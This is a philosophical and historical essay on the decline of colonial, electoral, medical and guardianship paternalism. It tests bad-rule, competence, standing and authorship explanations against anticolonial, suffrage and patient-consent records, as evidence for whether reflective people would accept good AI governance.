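# The historical decline of paternalism as evidence about where moral reflection leads

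## Four movements against benevolent rule and the explanations of them

Paternalism means deciding for other people, without their consent, on the grounds that it is good for them. *Paternalism* (Suber, 1999) traces the word to the Latin for father and takes as its model the parent, who acts for a child's good without needing the child's agreement. For much of history, people in power treated large classes of adults the same way. Over the past two centuries, much of the world has turned against four such arrangements: colonial rule, government without the vote, medical decisions that physicians made for their patients, and the institutional care and guardianship of disabled people. Defenders of each argued, often sincerely, that it served the people who lived under it.

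That history bears on whether people who had thought carefully about it would want AI systems to govern them, if those systems could govern well, perhaps better than people govern themselves. Some think they would not, because people have repeatedly thrown off rulers who claimed to know best, and deeper thought would presumably lead them to refuse AI rule too. The main rival interpretation is that the earlier rulers were selfish, mistaken or unaccountable, so their fall is weak evidence about a ruler with none of those faults.

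### What paternalism covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a stricter definition, on which X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X lacks Y's consent, and X does Z *only* because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Hardly any colonial government acted purely for the good of its subjects, so this definition excludes almost all of them. A wider definition, which requires only that the rulers justified their rule by the good of the ruled, covers all four cases. But those cases include a great deal of insincere or unsuccessful paternalism and perhaps very little benevolent rule, meaning rule by others that aims at the good of those ruled and largely achieves it.

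Paternalism also persists in democracies. The same encyclopedia entry opens with compulsory pension contributions, motorcycle helmet laws, beaches closed to swimmers when no lifeguard is present, and bans on ineffective drugs. Democracies have many such policies, and most voters tolerate them. The decline has been in a narrower practice, where one class of adults holds general authority over the affairs of another, whereas a legislature that requires helmets at least answers to an electorate that includes the riders.

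### The four changes

Colonial trusteeship got its most formal statement in 1919, in Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations. The article covered territories that the defeated powers had lost in the First World War, whose peoples it described as "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called the well-being of these peoples "a sacred trust of civilization" and placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", which had to report to the League every year. Some of the people who talked this way were sincere, such as the reformers Stilz (2015) describes in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*. Among them was the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society, which fought forced labour and lynching in the colonies but never questioned colonial rule itself. The United Nations General Assembly repudiated trusteeship in December 1960. Its *Declaration on Granting Independence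 to Colonial Countries and Peoples* called for a "speedy and unconditional end" to colonialism and passed with 89 states in favour, none against and nine abstaining. The old defence still had advocates in the debate, including Australia, which argued that without its administration the people of New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of advancement or self-government. By the United Nations' count, 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories in 1945; fewer than two million do now, in 17 territories.

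Until recently, most people could not vote for their government. Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao (2026), in *The rise of electoral democracy*, find that in the late eighteenth century only two of the 76 countries in their data, Britain and the United States, had both an elected parliament and an elected government, and both restricted the franchise heavily. Elsewhere monarchs and aristocrats ruled. The statesman Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), defended the unreformed British franchise by its results, calling the existing representation "perfectly adequate" to every purpose for which anyone could want it. Hamilton, in *The Farmer Refuted* (1775), quotes a different defence from the jurist William Blackstone. Blackstone wrote that states impose property qualifications to exclude people "suspected to have no will of their own", since a poor man would vote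 as his landlord or employer wished. This defence is only partly paternalistic, because the aim was also to stop the rich from controlling other people's votes. New Zealand became the first country with universal voting rights in 1893. Fewer than two dozen countries had them in practice at the end of the Second World War, and almost 150 did at the end of the Cold War.

The physician's authority is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts modern expectations with Hippocratic writings that advised doctors to "conceal most things from the patient", on the view that bad news could itself do harm. The American Medical Association's 1847 *Code of Medical Ethics* sets out the duties of physicians alongside the "obligations of patients to their physicians", and under it a careless doctor faces "no tribunal other than his own conscience". The drafters meant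 this as a plea for diligence, but it also describes a power that was not accountable to anyone else. A separate history, also titled *Informed Consent*, finds no firm basis for a commitment to consent before the late 1950s. Change then came quickly, and the association's position is now nearly the opposite of its old one. Its *1.1.4 Patient Responsibilities* (2022) states that "autonomous, competent patients control the decisions that direct their health care".

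In the nineteenth century, reformers in Europe and North America founded asylums and residential schools for people with mental illnesses and intellectual disabilities, partly to get them out of jails and poorhouses, and promised them shelter and training. Courts appointed guardians who could decide where a person lived, how to spend that person's money and whether to accept treatment. The courts relied on an old doctrine that made the sovereign a kind of parent to those unable to look after themselves. From the 1960s, many rich countries began to empty the large institutions. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2006, recognises the legal capacity of disabled people on an equal basis with others. Its supporters want to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, which means helping a disabled person to reach and express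 a decision. This is the least complete of the four changes, because guardianship laws remain in force in most of the world.

### The argument from the record

Put as an argument about AI, the history runs like this:

1. Over two centuries most societies came to reject these forms of rule, although each had defenders who presented it as good for the ruled.
2. The rejection came from moral reflection: people learned more, listened to those they had ignored, and found the old justifications wanting.
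3. Fuller reflection would carry people further in the same direction.
4. So people who had reflected ideally would refuse even good rule by AI.

Step 1 is broadly true, though the trend in government has recently reversed. Herre and colleagues count 117 electoral democracies in 2025, down from a peak of 130 in 2015. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) apply a more demanding standard in *Democracy Report 2026*. They find that 74 percent of the world's population lives in autocracies and that the level of democracy for the average person is back to where it was in 1978. How much this weakens the argument depends on why it happened. The argument is about what people think on reflection, and coups, civil wars and leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power can all happen without the governed changing their minds. But if institutions can become less democratic without anyone having reflected,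 they can also become more democratic that way, so step 2 needs evidence of its own.

Step 3 extrapolates from a trend, as does the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument from moral progress. Step 4 applies the result to the handoff, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems, which some writers on AI have proposed. The main difficulty is that "the same direction" is ambiguous. The movements might have been heading towards kinder treatment, truer beliefs about what people can manage, equality, or self-government. A trustworthy AI that governed well could fully provide kinder treatment.

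The argument is ultimately about idealized reflection, meaning what people would value if they were fully informed, reasoned without error and had as much time as they needed. Nobody in the historical record was in that position, so the record can at best show where some partial improvements in knowledge and reasoning led. Ideal reflection could also support some paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist view on which interference is justified when all of us would agree to it "given suitable knowledge and suitable motivation". People who know that they are prone to depression might accept short-term interventions against suicide, and people who know that they discount the future might accept compulsory seat belts. These examples leave open how much interference informed people would accept.

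### Four explanations

What the record implies for a good ruler depends on what people were objecting to.

The *bad-rule explanation* is that the movements objected because the rulers exploited, neglected or harmed the people they ruled. There are many examples. In King Leopold's Congo, Stilz recounts, officials took families hostage until the men delivered their quota of rubber, and up to half the inhabitants had died by the time Leopold's rule ended. If bad rule fully explains the objections, they should fade as rule improves, and the historical record gives little reason to expect objections to a ruler who governs well.

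The *competence explanation* is that the movements objected because the claim that they could not manage their own affairs was false. If so, paternalism should survive where incapacity is real, and in medicine it has. Under the American Medical Association's *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2022), a surrogate consents for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide. Philosophers call a related position soft paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. The 1960 declaration on colonialism fits the competence explanation less well. According to its third paragraph, inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". States that objected only to false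 claims of incapacity would have had no reason to rule out true ones, although the word "pretext" suggests that the drafters doubted many such claims were true.

Others favor the *standing explanation*, on which the movements objected to being placed beneath other people or at their mercy, however those people treated them. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in his republican theory of freedom, calls being at another's mercy domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used, so a slave with a gentle master is still dominated. The language of standing remains common at the United Nations. Global Issues' *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres on an organization where nations could meet "as equals, not as rulers and ruled".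 If standing is what matters, equal membership in a larger body should settle the complaint, and international law partly supports this. The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960) counts integration with an independent state as full self-government, provided that it rests on "complete equality" of citizenship and representation. But the Assembly also required that the people of the territory choose integration freely, by universal adult suffrage, which suggests that something besides standing also matters.

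On the *authorship explanation*, the movements objected because people want to make their own decisions, even when others would decide better. Authorship means making the decisions and institutions one lives under, rather than receiving good ones. Stilz, whose three accounts of why decolonization was required overlap with the explanations here, contrasts "makers" of institutions with "takers". A patient who asks the doctor to decide keeps authorship because she chose to delegate, but she loses it if the doctor takes over the decision without being asked. If this explanation is right, objections will persist under good and able rulers, and even under equal membership.

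| Explanation | What people objected to | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | Exploitation, neglect and harm | Objections fade as rule improves | Objections stay strong under rule that people agree is good |
| Competence | A false claim that they could not manage | Paternalism survives where incapacity is real | People reject paternalism even where they accept that the incapacity is real |
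| Standing | Being beneath others or at their mercy | Equal membership in a larger body is enough | People with full and secure equality still want to leave |
| Authorship | Someone else making their decisions | Objections persist under good, able rulers and equal membership | People settle contentedly under good rulers they did not choose and cannot direct |

The historical record rarely allows clean versions of these tests. Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922, and France gave Algerians full citizenship and the vote in the 1950s, yet both Ireland and Algeria left. Stilz takes this as evidence that enfranchisement is not enough. But Catholics, the great majority in Ireland, could not sit in that parliament until 1829, and full suffrage in Algeria came more than a century after the conquest, during a war of independence. A defender of the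 standing explanation can reasonably reply that neither people had ever been equal in any meaningful sense. The test for bad rule is also imperfect, because a ruler who becomes less brutal makes protest safer, so protest may grow even if harm was the only grievance.

More than one of the explanations can be true. Different movements may have had different grievances, members of one movement may have disagreed among themselves, and one person can resent being robbed, belittled and overruled all at once. To support the argument about AI, authorship must have been a strong enough motive to sustain an objection after the other grievances had gone, not just one motive among several. Stilz, who defends the value of authorship, concedes that a people with basic rights and the vote that merely feels alienated from its institutions has a weaker claim than one that is also oppressed and unrepresented,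 and that the weaker claim may not always justify imposing heavy burdens on others. Most colonies in 1945 had all of these complaints at once. Their case for independence was therefore strong, but it is hard to tell from them which complaint drove the objection.

### Individual and collective authorship

Authorship also comes in two forms, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Individual authorship concerns decisions about one's own body and life, such as whether to have an operation, where to live, and whom to marry. Mill defended it on the grounds that a person's way of arranging his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. Collective authorship concerns a people's institutions, which no single member controls. A voter in an electorate of millions has almost no chance of changing the result, so personal control on a larger scale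 can't be all that people value in collective self-rule. Stilz gives an example from university life. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, yet she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even to impose the candidate she preferred.

A society can have individual authorship without collective authorship, or the reverse. An autocracy can run hospitals that respect informed consent, and a newly independent democracy can restrict its citizens' private lives more than the colonial government did. Patients and disabled people mostly demanded individual authorship, while colonized peoples and people without the vote mostly demanded collective authorship. An AI that ran the economy, the courts and foreign policy but left every person free to refuse surgery and choose a home would take away collective authorship and leave much of individual authorship intact.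 The success of the patients' movement is at best indirect evidence against that sort of rule, so the case against it depends mainly on what the anticolonial and suffrage movements wanted.

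## What anticolonial and democratic movements asked for

Some of the best-known sayings of the anticolonial era rank self-government above good government. In context, most of the speakers conceded less about the merits of outside rule than the sayings suggest. Taken at face value, the sayings are the clearest support for the authorship explanation, because the speaker seems to accept that outsiders might govern better and rejects them anyway.

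### Sayings that put self-rule first

On 23 November 1905 Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, who led Britain's Liberal Party and would be prime minister within a fortnight, spoke at Stirling about Irish Home Rule, the proposal for a parliament in Dublin. J. A. Spender's biography, *Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman*, quotes him as saying that "good government can never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". He had just called good administration "a good thing in itself", so he was ranking two things he valued. But he was speaking as an ally of the Irish, to a party that disagreed about whether to mention Home Rule before an election. He advised Irish nationalists to accept any instalment of self-government, or even mere administrative improvement, that led up to the larger policy. He hoped that Ireland would end up a contented part of the Empire.

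Manuel Quezon, who led the campaign for Philippine independence from the United States, said that he preferred a government "run like hell by Filipinos" to one "run like heaven by Americans". According to Sunday Punch's *Remembering Quezon*, sources collected by the scholar Alfredo Saulo date the remark to about 1922. Both that article and quezon.ph's *That most famous phrase* (2025) print a longer version that includes a reason: "no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved". That reason changes the argument, because even someone who cared only about results could agree that a bad government its people can correct will eventually do better than a good one they can't.

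In December 1939, as president of the self-governing Philippine Commonwealth, Quezon repeated the phrase with "any foreigner" in place of "Americans" and promised to go on saying it as long as he lived (Quezon 1939, *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties*). But he denied having conceded that Filipinos would govern badly or that Americans could ever govern well. He said he had aimed the remark at Leonard Wood, an American governor-general who was trying to undo what a more sympathetic predecessor had done. He also listed American failings, including a law that sent tenant farmers to jail if they left their landlords while in debt. He had no objection to reopening the question of independence if the worry was economic weakness or foreign attack, but he rejected the premise that Filipinos could not run a democracy or would be freer under Americans. Most of his argument is about bad rule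 and a false claim of incompetence, and since he was willing to reopen the question on grounds of security, he was not treating self-rule as more important than everything else.

Kwame Nkrumah came closer to the literal meaning. On 10 July 1953, as prime minister of the Gold Coast, the British colony that became Ghana, he asked its Legislative Assembly to request independence, and the members agreed unanimously. In his speech he quoted the motto of the *Accra Evening News*: "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." He expected his government to make mistakes and wanted them to be "our own mistakes", because he thought people who can blame a foreign ruler for whatever goes wrong never develop a sense of responsibility. He also called the local economy healthy and said that Africans elsewhere were fighting "cruelties which we in this corner of Africa have never known".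 This makes his demand for independence hard to explain as a response to bad rule. But he also told the Assembly that self-government was "not an end in itself" but a means to a good life for everyone in the country.

The fourth saying, "We prefer poverty in liberty to riches in slavery", is the most misleading. Time's *Sékou Touré*, an obituary of Guinea's first president, presents it as his refusal to join the community of African states that Charles de Gaulle was proposing to set up under France. But Touré was bargaining over the terms of membership when he said it, in a speech de Gaulle heard in Conakry on 25 August 1958. Wurzer, in *Guinea in Einheit und Gleichheit*, shows that Touré did not refuse that day. He criticised the draft constitution and asked for changes, but also said that heart, reason and interest all led Guineans to choose "interdependence and freedom" in union with France.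 Du Bois (1962), in *The independence movement in Guinea*, likewise treats the speech as a threat to vote no if the constitution did not meet Touré's demands. As late as 12 September Touré was still insisting that he did not want secession. He came out clearly for a no vote two days later, at a party congress where delegates greeted him with shouts of "No".

### The drain and the pledge

Indian nationalists wrote at length about what British rule cost India. Dadabhai Naoroji, a Bombay scholar and businessman who sat in the British parliament from 1892 to 1895, argued as early as 1867 that nearly a quarter of the revenue raised in India left the country for good. His "drain of wealth" came mainly from the cost of government. Indians paid the salaries and pensions of British officials and soldiers, who saved their money in Britain or retired there to spend it. They also paid for a share of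 the administration in London. A domestic government would have spent these taxes in India, but the money went abroad, and India exported more than it imported to cover the payments.

Naoroji credited the British with law and order, and compared their rule to a "knife of sugar", smooth and sweet but still a knife. The word "un-British" in the title of his 1901 collection, *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India*, sums up his charge that the rulers were failing by their own standards. For much of his career he demanded better rule, asking Britain to employ Indians in place of expensive foreigners and to bear a fair share of imperial costs. By 1906, when he presided over the Indian National Congress, he was calling self-government the only and chief remedy, and he quoted Campbell-Bannerman's sentence from Stirling. He seems to have come to demand self-rule largely because of the drain of wealth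 from India, after decades of asking the British to stop it.

The pledge that the Congress issued for public meetings on 26 January 1930 is more mixed. The Congress first asserted an "inalienable right" of Indians to freedom and to the fruits of their labour, then a right to alter or abolish any government that deprives people of those things and oppresses them. It concluded that India must "therefore" cut its connection with Britain only after charging Britain with having ruined India economically, politically, culturally and spiritually.

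The economic complaints were about taxes out of proportion to income, a salt tax that fell hardest on the poor, the destruction of hand-spinning and other village industries, and the manipulation of customs duties and the currency. The political complaints were that no reform had given Indians real power, which concerns authorship, and that "the tallest of us have to bend before foreign authority", which concerns standing. British schools were accused of teaching Indians to hug their chains. The spiritual complaint was that disarmament and an occupying army had made Indians think they could not look after themselves, so that foreign rule had produced the incapacity its defenders cited.

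The pledge therefore contains all four explanations in about a page. The order of its argument favours bad rule, since it claims a right to abolish a government that has deprived and oppressed people. I would not put too much weight on this, though. The Congress wrote the pledge for crowds to recite, and may have emphasised bad rule because villagers who had never thought about sovereignty still knew the price of salt.

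### Readiness for independence

If the competence explanation is right, people will accept paternalism where the incapacity is real. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) more or less assumed this. Article 73 told colonial powers to develop self-government according to each territory's circumstances and the "varying stages of advancement" of its peoples, and it let those powers assess the stages themselves. The 1960 declaration on colonialism, General Assembly Resolution 1514, dropped this assessment. Its forty-three African and Asian sponsors asked for the immediate transfer of all powers "without any conditions or reservations".

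The sponsors could have had different reasons for refusing to let unreadiness delay independence. They may have thought most claims of unreadiness were false. They may have thought some were true but blamed colonial governments that had built few schools and would never have certified anyone as ready. Or they may have thought that a people's right to govern itself does not depend on how well it would do so. Nkrumah had made all three arguments seven years earlier. He told the Assembly that two and a half years of African ministers in office had disproved the "myth" that Africans could not manage their own affairs. He asked, "who but a people themselves can say when they are prepared?" He also called self-government an inalienable right, not to be measured by "colour or degree of social development".

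That last question might mean that no outsider can be trusted to judge, because outsiders gain by finding the people unready. An honest and well-informed judge would then solve the problem. It might instead mean that only a people's own willingness counts, as Nkrumah also said, in which case no judge would help. The resolution fits either reading. It counts against the competence explanation, but it is weaker evidence that people thought self-rule worth having even if it meant bad government, because hardly any of the sponsors expected that result. They asserted in the preamble that colonialism itself was holding back the social, cultural and economic development of the people under it.

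### Equality before independence

In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, the political scientist Adria Lawrence asked what people in the French empire had wanted before they wanted independence. Her answer is the most serious problem the documents raise for the authorship explanation, or at least for the version in which each people wants its own state.

McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18*, describe Lawrence's methods and debate her results with her. Lawrence compared France's 35 overseas colonies and territories between the wars and after 1945. She then used French colonial archives to follow movements within Senegal, Algeria and Morocco. For Morocco, she also built a monthly record of nationalist incidents from 1934 to 1956. She classified movements by what their members said and did because she could not verify their private loyalties.

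In 1945, as delegates in Paris began to draft a new constitution, people across the French empire were asking for different things. Ho Chi Minh had just declared Vietnam independent, and a Moroccan party was organising demonstrations for independence. But leaders from Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion wanted their territories to become ordinary French departments. In much of French Africa, Lawrence writes, leaders asked for the political rights of French citizens but wanted to keep their own cultures. Léopold Senghor, a Senegalese deputy, urged Africans to "assimilate, do not be assimilated". Some organisations in Algeria still wanted reform within the French system, even though the army and settlers had just killed thousands of people there after a nationalist demonstration at Sétif turned violent.

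Lawrence thinks such requests were an alternative to nationalism, though many historians treat them as an early, timid form of it. The reformers objected that French rule was authoritarian and wanted to democratise it, whereas the nationalists objected that it was foreign and wanted to end it. She finds that the demand for independence became dominant where France had left people no way to gain equality. Where France extended political rights, as in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana, Réunion, Polynesia, New Caledonia and parts of Senegal, calls for independence stayed muted.

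The Algerian politician Ferhat Abbas followed the same course. In 1936 he wrote that he had looked for an Algerian nation in history, among the living and in the cemeteries, and had not found one. He wanted Algerian Muslims to be French citizens without giving up Islamic family law. A bill that year would have given citizenship on those terms to twenty-odd thousand of them, but settlers opposed it and it failed. By 1958 he was president of the provisional government that the Algerian independence movement had set up in exile.

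Frederick Cooper, a historian of Africa, tells a similar story about West Africa in *Citizenship between Empire and Nation* (2014). A 1946 law turned France's colonial subjects into citizens, and Africans used this status to claim equal wages, equal family allowances and wider voting rights. Their leaders disagreed about what should replace the empire, but for most of the 1950s few prominent ones wanted small sovereign states. Senghor hoped for a federation of African territories that would join France in a larger confederation. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of the Ivory Coast wanted each territory to join a federation with France directly.

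Judged against the table of predictions, this evidence favours standing over separate authorship. People who simply wanted to make their own decisions as a people would not be expected to spend a decade asking for seats in someone else's parliament, where they could expect to be outvoted. They appear to have minded being subjects when others were citizens, and many were ready to stay once that changed.

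It is weaker evidence against the importance of authorship itself. Equal citizenship came with a vote, and the reformers asked for a share in making the laws as well as decent treatment under them. None of the leaders Lawrence and Cooper discuss proposed that France treat Africans as well as Frenchmen while Paris made all the decisions. They were willing to share authorship with foreigners on equal terms, which is very different from being willing to do without it.

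### Objections to Lawrence

In the reviews that McAllister and colleagues bring together, Paul MacDonald points out that the places where equality worked were small and had mostly been French for a long time. Harris Mylonas suspects that France may have offered equality where people were least likely to leave anyway. Lawrence replies that French decisions did not depend on expected resistance. She also relies on Senegal, where France gave citizenship to only some inhabitants, and where she can follow the same population as it gained and lost rights. This evidence helps, but it comes from one colony. France never gave full equality to a large colony, so nobody knows whether Algeria or Vietnam would have settled for it. Lawrence claims only that progress towards equality held back the demand for independence, not that it would have saved the empire.

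MacDonald also notes that each concession, in 1946 and again in 1956, brought further demands, and he infers that nothing short of full citizenship would have been acceptable. Lawrence sees such demands as how citizens of any democracy behave, and people in the new overseas departments kept making them after they had the vote. Some wanted more control at home. Aimé Césaire, the Martinican deputy who sponsored the law that made the island a department, had by 1958 founded a party that wanted Martinique to have its own powers within a federal France, but he still did not ask for independence. His case suggests that formal equality can remove the demand for a separate state without removing the demand for local decision-making, though he also complained that the promised equality in wages and social benefits was slow to arrive.

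A more general reply to the argument is that these leaders may have asked for what they could get. France jailed activists and put down protests by force, so a politician who wanted independence in 1946 had good reason to call it citizenship. Lawrence's own work on timing makes this plausible. Nine of the 11 French colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War had nationalist outbreaks, while none of the 21 that stayed under French control did. If people wait for an opportunity before they protest, a lack of protest doesn't show that they are content.

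There is direct evidence that some leaders made this kind of calculation. By Wurzer's account, Touré told student representatives in Conakry early in September 1958 that Guineans would be able to claim total independence in ten, fifteen or twenty years, perhaps much sooner, but that doing so for the moment sounded "adventurous". Sourou Migan Apithy of Dahomey, now Benin, addressed his territorial assembly in December 1958, on the day Dahomey became a republic. In *Discours du président Apithy devant l'Assemblée territoriale du Dahomey*, Apithy (1958) recalled saying in 1946 that the ideal was to decide the affairs of his own country, not to sit in Paris. By 1958 he had good reason to remember it that way, but his recollection may well be accurate.

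The reply works less well for Senghor, who described in great detail federal arrangements that would have been harder to negotiate than independence and useless as a disguise for it. Lawrence adds that African leaders went on considering federations after the empire had broken up, when they were free to choose the nation-state instead. I think the equality movements included both people who meant what they asked for and people who used it as a disguise for independence, in proportions we can't determine from the documents.

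A right to leave may have mattered more than the division of powers. In August 1958 the African party alliance to which Touré belonged was willing to hand defence, foreign policy and currency to the new community if the constitution recognised a right to independence. Its position resembled that of a patient who asks her doctor to decide but can change her mind. In September the Sawaba party in Niger objected to a version of the same community. It complained, in a statement reproduced by the digital archive CVCE (2015), that African states would have no power over the fields on which their development depended, including foreign policy, defence, currency, justice and higher education. It also protested that Africans would have no nationality of their own, and that a court chosen without consulting them would settle disputes with no appeal. Some of these complaints are about standing and some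 are about authorship, but I doubt that the party saw two separate problems.

### Fathers, husbands and the vote

The campaigns for the vote took place in countries without foreign rulers, so they did not raise the question of a separate state. Their opponents argued that people without the vote already had someone to look after their interests. The philosopher James Mill gave the classic statement of this argument in his essay *Government* (1820). Mill wanted a much wider franchise for men because he believed that anyone with power over others will use it for himself unless they can check him. But he thought it safe to leave out people whose interests are "indisputably included" in those of others. He put children in this group, and women too, because he believed that the interests of almost all women were included in those of their fathers or husbands. He thought that men under forty could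 also go without the vote, because older men would look after their sons. He expected labourers to take their opinions from the middle class, whose members advised and employed them. Others went further and said that a good employer spoke for his workers.

James Mill's claim that women's interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands implied that women already had benevolent rule. William Thompson, an Irish socialist, answered him in 1825 in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race*, a book he credited largely to the ideas of his friend Anna Wheeler. They argued mainly that Mill was wrong on the facts. Many women had no living father or husband, adult daughters had interests of their own, and the law gave a husband so much power over his wife that, on Mill's own view of human nature, he was bound to abuse it. These were all complaints that men did not serve women's interests. Thompson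 and Wheeler also made an objection that would hold even if men served those interests perfectly. They argued that if men and women had the same interests, that would be no reason to give one sex all the political rights, because it gives no ground for choosing between them.

The Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for votes for all men, argued mainly from results. In their first National Petition they described starving workmen, crowded workhouses and full pawnshops, and complained that "the few have governed for the interest of the few". They had expected relief from the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to much of the middle class, but it had not helped them. This was a fair test of Mill's claim about labourers, and the Chartists thought the middle class had failed it. The preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens told a rally near Manchester that universal suffrage was a "knife and fork question".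 But the petitioners also made an argument about rank, which would hold even if the workhouses had been empty: "We perform the duties of freemen; we must have the privileges of freemen."

Women's suffrage campaigners used the same mixture of arguments, with more emphasis on self-rule. The American *Declaration of Sentiments* (1848) lists injuries such as the husband's claim to his wife's wages, alongside the complaint that women had to obey laws "in the formation of which she had no voice". Emmeline Pankhurst, on trial in London in 1908, described how men's laws treated the poor women she had met as a Poor Law guardian. She also told the court that she and her fellow defendants were there "in our efforts to become law-makers". The purest case of *it is ours to decide* is probably Elizabeth Cady Stanton's speech *The Solitude of Self* (1892). She said the strongest reason for giving women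 a voice in government was their "birthright to self-sovereignty". However much women liked to lean on men, and men liked to support them, each woman had in the end to live her own life and answer for it, so Stanton's argument did not depend on whether men protected women well. She derived a collective right, the vote, from each woman's authorship of her own life.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and campaigned for black men's right to vote, made an argument in 1865 that separates the demand for equal standing from the demand for a say in government especially clearly. In *What the Black Man Wants*, he said that being denied the vote would do him "no great violence" under a monarchy or aristocracy, where few people had it. In the United States, where men generally could vote, excluding black men was to "brand us with the stigma of inferiority". Douglass had other arguments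 too, including that freedmen needed the vote to protect themselves from their former masters. But on this argument, he was wronged by being excluded from a vote that other men had, and a government that nobody elected would not have insulted him in particular.

### Words chosen to persuade

Everyone quoted here was trying to persuade someone, and that shaped what they demanded. Nkrumah read out statements by three British colonial secretaries that their policy aimed at self-government within the Commonwealth, and then asked for exactly that. In the French empire, where the official ideal was a Republic with universal principles, reformers held France to those principles and asked for citizenship. Lawrence argues more generally that a ruler's promises shape what people demand. So when the Gold Coast asked for self-government and Senegal asked for equality, they may have wanted much the same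 thing but expressed it in the terms their different rulers used.

Leaders also adjusted their principles to the politics of the day. *The Political philosophy of Manuel L. Quezon*, a hostile essay, describes Quezon as pro-American when the administration in Washington favoured his party and anti-American when it did not, and treats his remark about hell as part of his quarrel with Wood. Wurzer notes that within weeks of Guinea's referendum, Touré was denouncing African politicians who had supported a yes vote as allies of colonialism, although he had supported one himself until mid-September. He then published his speeches in a form that made him look consistent throughout. Lamine Guèye, once the leading Senegalese spokesman for assimilation, said at independence in 1960 that "one cannot hold back the ocean with one's hands".

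The rulers' own papers are no more reliable. In November 1942 French administrators in Morocco reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". Lawrence observes that a little over a year later, Moroccans had an independence party and mass demonstrations. Any evidence that subjects were happy under good colonial government is worth very little, because they could go to jail for complaining.

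It is also unclear whose wishes the documents record. Wurzer finds that for years before Touré's party took up the cause, villagers in Guinea had been refusing to work for their chiefs or pay them. The chiefs collected taxes for the French, often kept some of the money, and could compel people to work unpaid, so the villagers' grievances were about bad rule. The party's leaders had said that Guineans should decide for themselves, but after independence the party banned its rivals and decided for them.

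Still, speakers have to choose arguments their audiences will accept, and they claimed self-rule as a right before very different audiences, from an assembly in Accra to a courtroom in London. Many people evidently found the argument convincing. It is harder to tell from speeches how much they would have given up for self-rule, because most speakers promised it together with prosperity. The exceptions deserve more weight. They include the delegates who shouted "No" at Touré in Conakry, three weeks after de Gaulle had told Guineans that they could have independence but would have to take the consequences.

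## What patients and disabled people asked for

Doctors were better rulers than most colonial governors. They generally wanted their patients to recover, knew far more about medicine, and seldom gained much by keeping a patient ignorant. In 1847 the American Medical Association told patients that their obedience should be "prompt and implicit" and not to act on their own "crude opinions". It told doctors to be "the minister of hope and comfort to the sick" and to let someone else deliver alarming news where possible, because a doctor's words could shorten a life. It also discouraged gloomy forecasts because they exaggerated the importance of the doctor's services. Exploitation does not easily explain why people would object to this kind of authority. The patients' movement, and the disabled people's movement that grew alongside it, are therefore a closer test of benevolent rule than decolonization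 was.

### How consent became law

The judges and officials who wrote the law of consent had different reasons for it. Some were reacting to abuse, which better doctors would not commit. Some argued that patients value different things, so a doctor can get the medicine right and still make the wrong choice for a particular patient. A doctor who thoroughly understood that patient's values would avoid this mistake. Others claimed that the decision belongs to the patient, in which case even a better doctor would have no right to make it.

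Mary Schloendorff went into New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. By her account, she let the doctors examine a lump under ether but told them not to operate, and they removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene developed in her left arm and she lost some of her fingers. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the New York Court of Appeals that the wrong was trespass, not mere negligence, because every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He described the surgeon as one of the most eminent in the city and did not suggest that he had chosen badly, but this made no difference to the wrong because the decision was the patient's to make.

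Schloendorff still lost, because Cardozo held that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (Lombardo, 2025) uses the hospital's archive to show that her testimony was almost certainly true. Officials knew this, but for more than thirty years they had followed a policy of denying liability in every malpractice claim. The ruling was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Cardozo cited earlier consent cases from Illinois and Minnesota, and he required only that a patient agree to the operation, not that anyone explain its risks. He thought that telling a nervous patient at midnight about an operation planned for the next day might cause "needless and even harmful agitation".

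The judges at Nuremberg wrote *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) as part of the trial of Karl Brandt and other Nazi doctors, who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first rule makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the consent must be free of force, fraud and deceit. As the judges noted, defenders of human experiments appealed to results "for the good of society". The subjects were bearing risks for other people, so the abuse was not paternalistic. Requiring consent to such experiments leaves open whether a doctor may overrule someone for that person's own good.

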